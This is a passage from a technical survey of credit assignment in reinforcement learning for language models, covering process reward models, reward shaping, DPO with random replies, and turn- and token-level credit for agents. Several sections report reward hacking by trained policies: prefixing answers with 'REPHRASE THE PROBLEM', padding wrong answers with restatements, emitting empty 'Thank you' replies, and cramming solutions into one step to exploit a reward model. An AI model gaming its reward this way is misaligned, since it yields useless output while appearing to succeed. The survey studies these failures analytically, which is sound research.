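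Here A_max is the largest possible advantage, and εₜ is the largest total variation distance between the policies at position t, meaning the most probability that moves from some tokens to others. κ̄ is the largest KL divergence at each position, averaged over positions. The square arises because a change at one token changes the context for all later tokens, and the policy's token probabilities in those contexts have changed too.

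If A_max is 1, the first bound is below 1 only when the εₜ add up to less than about 0.71. That allows an average change of 0.0007 per token over 1,000 tokens, but only 0.000007 over 100,000. For a long agent run, the bound therefore gives a useful guarantee only if the two policies are almost identical. But it is a worst-case limit, so a large value doesn't mean that training will fail.

In their work on Trust Region Masking, Li and colleagues calculate a similar bound for a response of 4,096 tokens with a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 per token. The bound is 1,677, although the reward is never more than 1. They also derive two tighter bounds, one that grows with T^(3/2) and one that can grow in proportion to T. With the same divergence per token and a divergence of 0.01 for the whole response, these bounds are 35 and 8.2, which are still too large to guarantee an improvement.

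Trust Region Masking and FlashREINFORCE both accept or reject whole responses, because masking a single token removes its gradient but leaves later tokens following text that the current policy might not have written. Trust Region Masking rejects a response if the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold, so longer responses are more likely to be rejected. FlashREINFORCE uses an estimate of the average divergence, which can hide a large divergence at one token in a long response. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still masks individual tokens, but does so more strictly when too much divergence has accumulated earlier in the response.

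Hu and colleagues tested their rule on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, applying the same threshold of 0.001 either to each response's average or to individual tokens. The whole-response version remained stable for 2,160 updates, but the token version collapsed, with its training reward falling from 0.18 to 0.01 by update 1,237. This is evidence for whole-response rejection, but the two rules also differ in strictness, because a threshold that few averages exceed can still remove the most-changed tokens from nearly every response.

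The rule helped moderately over longer training. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on responses about four updates old, averaged 33.7% on two AIME competitions after about 5,900 updates, compared with 30.6% without the rule. A 30-billion-parameter MoE model that used a Python tool, trained on responses about eight updates old, averaged 64.0% without the rule after 1,000 updates, compared with 66.5% with a threshold of 0.01 and 64.7% with a threshold of 0.001 and Routing Replay. The rule therefore wasn't essential for stability over that period.

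Removing both the rule and the token ratios hurt performance far more on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks that allowed up to 50 actions. After 40 updates, the success rate on unseen games was 27.6%, compared with 77.6% with both in place. The test didn't separate the effects of the two corrections.

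## Treating reasoning steps as actions

The step-level framing treats a unit such as a sentence, a line of algebra or a step in a proof as one action. These units are longer than a token but shorter than a whole response, and a person could judge each one. The state sₕ is the prompt plus the steps so far, the policy writes the next step aₕ, and the transition appends it, as in the token-level framing. A step's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model needs no change. If a 2,000-token solution has 40 steps, its horizon falls from 2,000 to 40.

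### Where one step ends

Developers have to choose a rule for dividing a response into steps. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) ends a step at each line break, while *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ends it at each blank line. These rules are simple, but they let the policy control where steps end, and training may teach it to put a whole solution on one line.

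A badly placed boundary makes a step hard to score. If "15 × 12 = 180" is split after the equals sign, the step ending in "15 × 12 =" is neither right nor wrong, and the next step gets the credit for the arithmetic. A step can also be too long. If it contains both a mistake and its correction, a single score can't reward the correction without also rewarding the mistake.

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides responses into macro-actions, an older RL idea in which the agent treats a sequence of basic actions as one decision. Macro-actions can differ in length, which makes the problem a semi-Markov decision process. The method is ordinary token-level RLHF when each macro-action is one token, and it approximates a contextual bandit when the whole response is one macro-action. Chai and colleagues tried segments of fixed length, segments of random length, grammatical phrases, and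 segments that end where the next token is unusually surprising. Fixed-length segments worked best, although they ignore meaning.

PPO with macro-actions reached ordinary PPO's reward 1.7 to 2 times as fast. People and GPT-4 also preferred its responses, but each comparison used only 50 prompts, so its win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

With five-token segments as actions, a token 100 positions before the end is only 20 actions away from it. With λ = 0.95, this raises the weight of the final reward at that token from 0.6% to 36%. Raising λ to 0.99 in token-level PPO would have much the same effect, so the speed-up doesn't show that short runs of tokens are natural units of language.

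### Three ways to score a step

Suppose a shop has 15 boxes of 12 pencils, and 7 pencils are broken. Asked how many are intact, a model writes the three steps below. The success rates are invented, and the chance of a correct answer before the first step is 0.60.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of finishing correctly | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need the number of intact pencils." | Yes | 0.60 | 0 |
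| "15 × 12 = 180" | Yes | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| "180 − 7 = 183, so the answer is 183." | No | 0 | −0.90 |

Whether a step is correct doesn't depend on which policy writes the remaining steps, but the chance of finishing correctly after it does. That chance is the step's action value, Q. The change in the chance from before the step to after it is the step's advantage, which Setlur and colleagues call progress.

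A step that restates the question is correct and leaves a good chance of success, but it makes no progress. The chance of success also depends on the earlier steps. In one of Setlur and colleagues' examples, a search that keeps the partial solutions most likely to succeed retains a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raised it by 0.20 from a lower starting point.

A step's correctness also doesn't always match how much progress it makes toward the answer. A true statement may start a calculation that the model can't finish, and a wrong guess may lead it to a better approach. Setlur and colleagues argue that rewards should measure progress, because a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to find the answer. This is reasonable when only the answer matters, but less so for a proof, where every step has to be valid.

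A process reward model (PRM) scores individual steps, while an outcome reward model predicts only whether the final answer is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines a PRM in terms of whether each step is correct, but other researchers train PRMs to predict the chance of success.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) made an influential case for scoring individual reasoning steps. Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on 1 to 200 solutions per problem, varying only the supervision at each size, and used a larger reward model to label the steps. Step labels produced better reward models than outcome labels at every dataset size. Part of the advantage over checking final answers came from solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which a final-answer check marks as correct.

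Human labels are expensive, so later projects labeled each step with an estimate of its chance of success, made by sampling completions from that step. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that these labels are often worse than human ones. If they are meant to show correctness, they would probably err in both directions, because a correct step gets a low score when the model can't finish the problem and a wrong step gets a high score when the model recovers. Zhang adds that scores from a process reward model or a judge are only proxies for credit unless researchers check them against actual continuations.

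### Rewards that cancel

The changes in the pencil solution add up to −0.60, which is the final score of 0 minus the starting chance of 0.60. With a correct last step, they would have added up to +0.40. The total for every solution to this problem is its final score minus 0.60, so adding restatements does not raise the total.

This is potential-based shaping, as in DPO's implied token rewards, with the chance of success as the potential Φ. The added terms sum to −Φ(x), here −0.60, for every response to the prompt, so the best policy stays the same. This holds even if the potential is inaccurate. If a PRM overestimates the chance of success by 0.2 after some step, the reward for that step is 0.2 too high and the reward for the next is 0.2 too low, so the errors cancel over the whole response.

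The same cancellation limits shaping. If an update counts all later rewards, shaping leaves the average gradient unchanged, just as spreading the final score over the tokens does. So when every sampled response fails, shaping can't, on average, make the update favor the one that came closest to succeeding.

Setlur and colleagues' method goes beyond this. It measures progress under a second policy μ, called the prover, and gives each step the weight

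$$Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)$$

The weight includes only the immediate change in the prover's chance of success. If it included the later changes too, they would cancel, and the choice of prover would not affect the average update. Leaving them out lets the prover add information, but the guarantee about the best policy no longer holds. Suppose one step gives the current policy a 0.6 chance of success and leaves the prover's chance unchanged, while another gives the policy a 0.5 chance but raises the prover's by 0.3. With α = 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, so the update favours the second step, even though the current policy succeeds less often after it.

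If the prover is the policy itself, the extra term changes only the size of the average update. A very strong prover also adds little, because it can solve the problem after almost any step. Suppose the policy has a 5% chance of success after one step and a 10% chance after another. A prover that gives the policy four attempts and succeeds if any of them does has chances of 19% and 34%, which makes the difference between the steps clearer. With 128 attempts, both chances exceed 99.8% and the difference almost disappears.

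In experiments with 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, RL with these progress rewards reached over 7% higher accuracy on mathematics than RL with outcome rewards alone, while earlier automated PRMs had gained only 1–2%. It also matched the accuracy of the outcome-only runs about six times as fast, though this speedup excludes the many extra completions needed to train the progress predictor. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter one, which the models being trained soon outperformed.

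The researchers also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in it. The model learned to begin answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", since a strong prover could still succeed after that step. One such response ended with −2 when the correct answer was −12. If the update were averaged exactly over all possible steps, the two rewards would give the same result, because they differ only by a baseline. Training uses only a few samples, and without the baseline a useless step still gets a positive reward.

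### Adding up scores or taking the worst

Correctness scores do not cancel in this way, so a policy can increase their sum by adding easy steps. In the table, each correct step scores +1 and each wrong step scores −1.

| Solution to the pencil problem | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, two steps | 2 | +1 |
| Wrong, three steps as above | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, with three more restatements | 4 | −1 |

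A wrong answer padded with restatements of the question can have the highest sum of step rewards. A policy that maximises this sum can therefore learn to restate the question and then answer it wrongly, even when the process reward model (PRM) judges every step correctly.

PRMs also make mistakes that a policy can exploit, so *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using them as the main reward. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's developers classed PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt, and cites the developers on the risk that a policy exploits rewards produced by a neural network.

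*Stop Summation* proposes replacing the sum with the minimum. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they commonly rate each solution by its worst step, and Cheng and colleagues apply the same rule in training. If w is the worst step, the return is

$$G_h = \begin{cases} \min(r_h, \dots, r_H) & \text{if } h \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } h > w \end{cases}$$

In the pencil example, all three steps get −1. With summed credit, the restatement would get +1, the multiplication 0 and the error −1.

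The rule works properly only if wrong steps have negative scores. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.9. A next step that scores 0.5 gets a return of 0.5, while one that scores 0.95 gets 0 if no later score falls below 0.9, so the worse step gets more credit. Cheng and colleagues' PRM usually avoids this by giving incorrect steps negative scores.

They trained this PRM on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset from Lightman and colleagues, then used the PRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both runs with summed credit collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 their average score on five mathematics tests was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum instead of the sum, PRM rewards alone reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for checked answers alone. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the PRM result to 53.3%. These PRM runs needed about 30% as many steps as the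 run with checked answers alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

The collapse is strong evidence against summed credit with this PRM. The benefit of combining the two rewards is less certain, because almost all of it came from one test with 40 problems, where the score was 82.5% instead of 60%. On the other four tests, the averages were 46.0% for the combination, 45.4% for the PRM and 45.3% for checked answers. However, the combination also had the highest average with two other base models.

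Taking the minimum delayed exploitation of the PRM but didn't prevent it. At about step 270, the run without checked answers began producing empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Thank you." The PRM gave these responses high scores because it scores each step without information about whether more text will follow. Another version, which subtracted the average reward per step as its baseline, penalised solutions with more steps. The model learned to write its whole solution as a single very long step, which left the PRM no separate steps to score.

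### Step credit without human labels

*Attention as a Compass* estimates the value of reasoning steps by sampling continuations from them. The policy first writes several solutions, and the software picks two early steps in each that later text attends to strongly. The policy then branches from those steps, writing new continuations. A step's value is the share of its continuations that succeed, and its advantage combines the improvement in value over the prompt with the improvement over the previous branching point.

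On six mathematics benchmarks, the method averaged 57.2% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 68.7% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 55.0% and 66.3% for GRPO. TreeRL, an earlier method with the same formula for step advantages, averaged only 55.1% and 66.9%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the other changes, which include better branching points and more sampling on hard problems, and step credit alone may contribute little here.

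*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the PRM with a program that checks each step against a declared type. This needs no step labels and leaves no learned judge that the model could exploit, but a type check alone would accept "15 × 12 = 190" because 190 is a number. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a learned judge and rewards it only for predicting whether a whole solution is correct. This training also makes the judge's written reasoning better at checking steps. The argument depends on the assumptions that the validity of the steps determines the outcome and that the judge can't predict the outcome without reasoning about the steps.

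Open-ended tasks such as medical advice have no answer key, so a judge model scores the responses. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the judge's score among a response's tokens according to how strongly each one influenced the verdict. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 68.9 on research questions, compared with 65.9 when trained using GRPO with a single score per response. The judge was a frozen copy of the initial model, so the gain didn't require a stronger judge.

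### Partial credit when success is rare

Clay and colleagues tested whether partial credit can help when a pass-or-fail reward gives training almost nothing to reinforce. They call their partial-credit rewards "dense", but each response still gets a single score at the end, so the experiments don't show whether giving credit for individual steps helps.

One task was to produce the film quotation mentioned earlier. The sparse reward was given only for the exact words, with a deduction for extra text. The dense reward used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The edit distance between the output and the quotation was divided by the length of the longer text, and the result was subtracted from 1.

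The other task was a problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many integer pairs between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into two lines with 51 and 67 such points. Both lines include the origin, so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. The sparse reward was 1 for 117 and 0 for anything else. For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked each finished response for five milestones, such as a correct factorisation or a correct count for one line. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The near miss of 118 earned 0.6 and the correct answer earned 1, before deductions for repetitive reasoning and bad formatting.

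Later milestones earned larger rewards to keep the policy from stopping at the easy ones. Before RL, Clay and colleagues also fine-tuned some models to make the target more likely and others to suppress it. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Task and starting model | Before RL | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | over 98 |
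| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| AIME problem, target made more likely | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| AIME problem, target suppressed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Sparse rewards did badly at most of the low starting rates, and dense rewards often did much better. The difference on the AIME problem is far too large to be explained by having only 128 test samples. Clay and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards cause RL's apparent inability to teach new behaviour, and that sufficiently dense and accurate rewards can overcome it.

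The results support the narrower claim that partial credit made rare successes common. No model that started with a 0.00% success rate succeeded with either reward, and the unmodified model in the AIME experiment already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts. The starting rate can't fully explain the results, because sparse rewards worked almost perfectly from a starting rate of 3.52% on the quotation but barely helped from 3.92% on the AIME problem.

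The partial credit helped because, unlike potential-based shaping, it gave some wrong responses a higher total reward than others. This provides a signal even when every sample fails, but it can also lead the policy to a near miss. When Clay and colleagues used the dense reward on the model with the suppressed AIME answer, its average reward rose to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at zero. They interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is also the reward for answering 118, so the model may have settled on that wrong answer. In the quotation task, a copy with one wrong letter still earned about 0.985, which may explain why the models that already produced the quotation often did worse with dense rewards than with sparse ones.

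The tasks are highly artificial. Each experiment trained and tested a model on a single target, and the researchers wrote the dense rewards knowing the right answer, the useful milestones and the most likely mistake. The experiments show that accurate partial credit can help a model find one known solution, but not that developers can supply such rewards for thousands of problems or that the skill transfers to new ones.

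## Conversations and tool use as multi-turn problems

In the problems so far, the model wrote every token after the prompt. In a conversation or a task with tools, users and programs write part of the text, and the model can influence their replies but can't choose them. The turn-level framing treats each complete message from the model as one action and the reply as part of the transition.

### The turn-level decision process

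This framing treats the interaction as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The state sₜ includes the condition of any files, databases and websites, and what the user knows and wants. The observation oₜ is a user's message or a tool's output, and the action aₜ is the message the model writes given the history hₜ.

Hidden facts make replies unpredictable even when nothing in the environment is random. Two users can type the same request and mean different files. The model can't tell these users apart, so it faces a random reply with probability P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), averaged over all the states that fit the history. An episode with T messages has the probability

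$$p(\tau) = p(o_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\prod_{t=0}^{T-2}P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues divide the model's actions into text and tool calls, and assume that text leaves the environment unchanged. This assumption is reasonable for an agent's private reasoning but fails when the user is part of the environment, because a question to the user changes what the user thinks about and writes next.

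Each message is a sequence of tokens, so an episode can be described turn by turn or token by token. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prove that the two descriptions have the same return when the discount factor γ is 1. When γ is below 1, the returns differ because discounting at every token shrinks a late reward far more than discounting at every message.

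### Which tokens to train on

The table describes an episode in which a user asks an assistant to delete "the old report" from a folder of three reports, and the assistant checks before it acts. After the last message, a program tests whether the right file is gone and the other two are still there.

| Turn | Observation | Action | Hidden part of the state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | A tool call that lists the folder | The file names, and which file the user means | 0 |
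| 2 | Three file names | A question about which file to delete | Which file the user means | 0 |
| 3 | The user's answer, which names the March draft | A tool call that deletes the March draft | Whether the user named the right file | 0 |
| 4 | A confirmation from the file system | A message that the draft is gone | Whether the user named the right file | 1 |

Training applies only to the tokens in the action column. The reply probabilities drop out of the policy gradient, as all transition probabilities do, so the training software has to leave the observation tokens out of the loss, which is called observation masking. The masked tokens stay in the context because the model's later messages depend on them.

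Without the mask, a successful episode would also make the model more likely to write the file names and the user's answer on its own. The extra gradient terms don't average to zero, because the model never sampled those tokens. In the worst case, the model could learn to invent the user's answer instead of waiting for it.

The mask also has to apply to the token count used to average the loss. If the model wrote 80 tokens and the replies contain 400, dividing the loss by all 480 makes the update six times smaller than dividing by 80, and longer tool output would shrink it further.

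A token-level critic also has to skip over the replies. Ren and colleagues do this by treating the value at the start of the next message as the value after the last token of the current one. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 0.60 just before the assistant finishes its question and 0.95 once the user has answered. The last token of the question then gets credit for the whole increase of 0.35, including any part that came from luck in the user's answer.

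*Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the long masked sequence by storing each call to the model as a separate record of its input, output and reward. In the paper's example, an agent answers a question by searching a collection of documents. One record has the question as its input and the model's search query as its output. Another has the question and the retrieved passages as its input and the model's answer as its output. A credit rule then assigns part of the episode's return to each record, so training can use ordinary single-response methods.

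This suits agents that build a new prompt for each call instead of extending one transcript, and it keeps training sequences short. Luo and colleagues also let developers add rewards for events such as a successful tool call. As with correctness scores for reasoning steps, a policy could earn these rewards by making easy calls that don't help the user.

### Logged turns and whole conversations

A simpler approach is to cut logged conversations into single turns. Each logged history becomes a prompt, the model writes the next message, and a person or reward model scores that message immediately. This takes less work because nobody has to continue the conversation, and any single-response method can be used.

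Single-turn training sets the discount factor γ between turns to 0, so a message gets no credit for what it makes possible later. Suppose an assistant can either delete a plausible file, which is the right one a third of the time, or ask which file the user means, which leads to the right deletion 95% of the time. If raters give the deletion 0.6 and the question 0.4, single-turn training favours the deletion, whereas training on the outcome of the whole conversation favours the question.

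Logged histories also come from whichever assistant handled the original conversations. If that assistant rarely asked questions, the data contain few histories in which a user has just answered one. A model that learns to ask questions will then often have to respond to users' answers, which it has had little practice doing.

Labelling each logged message with the conversation's final outcome accounts for later turns, but it can confuse cause and effect. Zhang proves that it may be impossible to tell from text histories, actions and outcomes even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a support team speaks to customers by phone but logs only its written messages. Half the customers are angry. The staff hear this and offer those customers a refund, and they give the others an explanation. Everyone ends up satisfied.

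The logs would be identical in two different cases. Refunds might satisfy everybody, while an explanation would have failed with the angry customers. Or explanations might satisfy everybody, while a refund would have offended the calm ones. Choosing a refund over an explanation raises the average chance of satisfaction by 0.5 in the first case and lowers it by 0.5 in the second.

A policy that generates its own conversations avoids this problem because it chooses each message using only the history it sees and its own random sampling. A customer's tone of voice can't affect that choice if it is missing from the history. Each turn of online training is therefore a small randomised experiment. Developers can also test a message by restoring the same state and trying an alternative, but Zhang stresses that feeding the same text back to the model does not restore a database or a website to its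 earlier condition.

### When luck looks like a choice

The policy gradient is still valid when replies are random, but the best policy no longer generally matches the one obtained by reweighting whole trajectories. Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy chooses each of two messages half the time. One message always earns 1. The other earns 2 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the reply.

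Both messages have an expected reward of 1, so the closed-form optimum under the KL penalty multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor, and the best policy still chooses each half the time. We can compare this with applying the factor e^R to complete trajectories, as one could if the model wrote everything after the prompt.

| Trajectory | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × e^R | After rescaling |
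|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure reward | 0.50 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.39 |
| Gamble, won | 0.25 | 2 | 1.847 | 0.53 |
| Gamble, lost | 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.07 |
| Sum | 1 | | 3.456 | 1 |

The gamble now has a probability of 61%. It also wins 88% of the time in the reweighted distribution, although its real chance of winning is fixed at 50%. The calculation treats the gamble's outcome as something the policy can choose.

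A weaker penalty makes the error larger. For example, with β = 0.1, the choice might be between a sure score of 0.6 and an even chance of 1 or 0. The correct optimum gives the gamble a probability of 27%, because its average score is lower, but reweighting trajectories would give it 96%. With pass-or-fail rewards, reweighting raises the relative probability of the message with the higher chance of success, though not by the correct amount.

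Training that imitates the best episodes can lead to a similar mistake. If developers sample four episodes from the even policy in the table and keep only the highest-scoring one, 69% of the episodes they keep contain the gamble. A policy gradient also includes the gamble's losses, so it treats the two messages as equally good.

### What remains of DPO's cancellation

DPO relies on a related cancellation. In text that the model writes alone, a response's total reward equals the sum of its scaled log-ratios plus V*(x), which is the same for both responses to a prompt. With random replies, the total is

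$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)} + V^*(h_0) + \sum_t\Bigl(V^*(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*(h_{t+1})\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The last sum measures luck, since each term is the value after the actual reply minus the average value over all possible replies. Comparing two conversations that start the same way cancels V*(h₀) but not the luck terms. Computing those terms would require the probabilities of the replies and the value function V*, and DPO has neither. In the gamble, both messages have a log-ratio of 0 and V*(h₀) is 1. The luck term is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for the sure reward.

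DPO can still give the right answer by accident. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers the sure reward 27% of the time when the gamble wins and 73% of the time when it loses. The average is 50%, so DPO correctly favors neither option. But suppose the gamble has a 10% chance of paying 10 and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected reward is still 1, but people now prefer the sure reward in 66% of comparisons. With unlimited data, DPO would gamble only 34% of the time, because it learns how often people prefer the gamble and not by how much. Reweighting trajectories would instead make the policy gamble 99.9% of the time.

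Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, derive the extra terms in an equivalent form and propose a repair, which is to recover the advantage instead of the reward:

$$A^*(h,a) = Q^*(h,a) - V^*(h) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)}$$

Here Q* is the immediate reward plus the expected V* after the reply. This expectation averages over the possible replies, so the identity holds however random they are. In both gambles, each message correctly has an advantage of 0.

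Oh and colleagues use the identity to score finished episodes, not as a new training loss. They compare a released model's token probabilities with those of its base version and combine the log-ratios into one score per episode. For each task, the model makes eight attempts and the method picks one. Averaged over four tests of tool use, the chosen attempts of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model succeeded 38.8% of the time, compared with 33.1% for an average attempt. For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 62.1% and 54.7%. The best way of combining the log-ratios differed between tasks, and the researchers chose it separately for each, which probably inflates these results. They report that a single fixed rule also beat the other scoring methods.

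The identity requires an optimal policy and the correct reference, and outsiders can rarely check either for a released model. Oh and colleagues argue that the identity also holds for models trained with clipping and no KL penalty, because clipping keeps the policy close to the reference. Their proof assumes that the probability ratio between the policy and the reference stays within the clipping range. In practice, clipping compares the policy with the version that sampled the latest batch, so many small updates can take it far from the reference.

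In a smaller experiment with a known reference, the method was tested on two games. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where moves always work as intended, it picked a successful attempt out of 128 in all 64 tests. In FrozenLake, where a move works as intended only 80% of the time, it did better than random choice but far worse than the best possible selection. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a score for decisions is not meant to pick out the luckiest attempt.

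The same property can help in training if people judge a conversation by the quality of the assistant's decisions, as the regret model assumes, because their comparisons then measure exactly the advantages. If they judge by how the conversation turned out, the luck terms remain a problem.

### From one score per episode to credit for each turn

The most direct way to train an agent is to apply GRPO to whole episodes, which gives every token in an episode the same advantage. If the assistant lists the folder, asks a sensible question and then deletes the wrong file, all three actions get the same penalty.

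Turn-level critics are designed to separate them. ArCHer, a 2024 method by Zhou and colleagues, trains a critic to predict the value of whole messages and uses those values to train the policy that writes the tokens. The later Turn-PPO also estimates one value and one advantage per message, and it applies PPO's ratios and clipping to the whole message.

As with macro-actions, a shorter horizon lets the final reward influence early decisions. In a task with 64 turns and λ = 0.95, the final reward still has a weight of about 4% at the first turn.

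Preference methods can also work with whole conversations. Shani and colleagues (2024) collect comparisons between two complete conversations and train towards a policy that wins these comparisons against any other. Their method extends the game-based methods for single responses and doesn't need an underlying reward. Raters also don't have to guess where a half-finished conversation will lead.

REFUEL, a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues, generates two different messages from the same history and continues both conversations to the end. It adjusts the policy so that the change in the log-ratio between the two messages predicts the difference in their final rewards. Because it minimises a squared error, the prediction approaches the average difference. This is 0 for both gambles above, so the luck that distorts DPO's training averages out. The histories come from the policy being trained,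 which also reduces the mismatch with logged data.

GiGPO, a 2025 method by Feng and colleagues, assigns credit to single turns without a critic or extra continuations. It groups turns from different episodes of the same task where the agent received an identical observation, then compares the returns that followed. Suppose four episodes reach the list of three reports. In two of them the assistant asks which file the user means, and both succeed. In the other two it guesses, and one succeeds. Without discounting, the average return is 0.75, so asking gets +0.25 each time, the successful guess also gets +0.25, and the failed guess gets −0.75. GiGPO adds this step credit to the ordinary credit for the episode.

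*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes results from Feng and colleagues for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's success rate on the household game ALFWorld was 72.8% with GRPO and 86.7% with GiGPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it was 56.8% with GRPO and 67.4% with GiGPO.

However, the same observation can appear in different situations. If one user has already said "the March draft" before the list appears, asking again wastes time, but GiGPO would still group that episode with the others. The method also suits text games, whose programs repeat the same sentences, better than open conversation, where two users rarely reply in the same words.

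The 2026 paper keeps GiGPO's groups but changes the weights on episode credit and step credit. Its method, GACA, gives step credit more weight when the model's message was unusually improbable for that episode, on the theory that such messages mark real decisions. On ALFWorld, the success rate was 85.9% with episode credit alone, 84.6% with step credit alone, 93.1% with the best fixed mixture, and 96.9% with GACA. Shuffling GACA's weights within each episode lowered its success rate to 88.5%.

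Step credit alone was therefore no better than a single score per episode, probably because it is estimated from small groups with mismatched histories. The benefit came from combining the two.

### Dividing a turn's credit among its tokens

Once a message has its credit, the training software can divide it among the tokens. Ren and colleagues and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, use the same basic formula for token i of message t:

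$$A_{t,i} = A^{\text{turn}}_t + \alpha\left(A^{\text{token}}_{t,i} - \bar A^{\text{token}}_t\right)$$

The bar denotes the average over the message's tokens, so the term in brackets changes how credit is distributed among the tokens but not the average credit. If a message has a turn advantage of +0.3 and its three tokens have token advantages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0, then with α = 1 the tokens receive 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.3.

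Ren and colleagues were motivated by the finding that, in one search agent's training run, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in their critic's predicted value within an episode. This suggests that the critic learned mostly about the results of searches rather than individual words, although its predictions may not match the true values.

*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each message's credit by a share for each token, instead of adding the message and token terms. A message's credit is the estimated value after the reply minus the estimated value before the message, plus any reward. These credits add up to the episode's advantage even if the intermediate estimates are wrong. A copy of the model, given the result of the action, then rates each token again, and tokens that look better in hindsight get a larger share of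 positive credit. Because shares are never negative, a token in a successful message can get less credit than its neighbours but can't be penalised, whereas under the additive formula it can. This prevents rating errors from penalising good tokens, but it also means that a harmful phrase in an otherwise useful message isn't penalised.

Ma and colleagues also average the loss within each message before averaging over messages. Otherwise a 100-token command would have ten times the weight of a 10-token command with the same credit.

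The next table compares success rates in per cent. ScienceWorld is a text game about science experiments, and BrowseComp-Plus is a test of difficult web searches. The full method combines turn and token credit, except in the last row, where it combines episode and step credit.

| Study | Task and model size | Episode credit | Turn or step credit only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Sokoban, 3 billion | 28.7 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
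| Chen and colleagues | ScienceWorld, 7 billion | 38.1 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| Ren and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus, 4 billion | 39.3 | 41.8 | 48.1 |
| Ma and colleagues | ScienceWorld, 7 billion | 45.4 | 46.8 | 48.9 |
| *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 85.9 | 84.6 | 96.9 |

The full method did best in every row, but its gain over episode credit ranges from 3.5 to 56 points. The Sokoban gap depends partly on how rarely the agent gets a reward. When Chen and colleagues added rewards for progress during the game, GRPO's score rose from 28.7% to 60.9%, while their method's fell slightly, to 80.7%.

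Ma and colleagues' row is the most careful test of credit itself. Their full method scored 13.4 points higher on ScienceWorld than their own GRPO run, which reached 35.5%, but the full method also trains the model to imitate the copy that sees the results of its actions. The 45.4% in the table comes from a run that kept this imitation and the token shares and removed only the separate credit for each action, so adding that credit accounts for a gain of 3.5 points. The same comparison gives 2.1 points on ALFWorld and 1.9 on WebShop, all averaged over three training runs.

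The other studies measured less of the random variation. Ren and colleagues trained once per setting, and the repeated tests in the Sokoban and ALFWorld rows reused a single trained model. Results can also be sensitive to what the critic learns. In Chen and colleagues' WebShop experiments, a policy trained with turn credit alone succeeded 68.0% of the time when its critic learned only turn values, and 59.8% when the critic also learned token values. I therefore trust the direction of these results more than their size.

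Finer credit assignment can also take more data and time. Ma and colleagues estimate values by restoring two earlier points in each episode and continuing from each one four times. This requires 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as their main baseline, though only 1.25 times the training time. Chen and colleagues kept just 2 of the critic's 28 layers, which cut the time spent on it by about 90%, and the agent's success rate went up.

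### Simulated users

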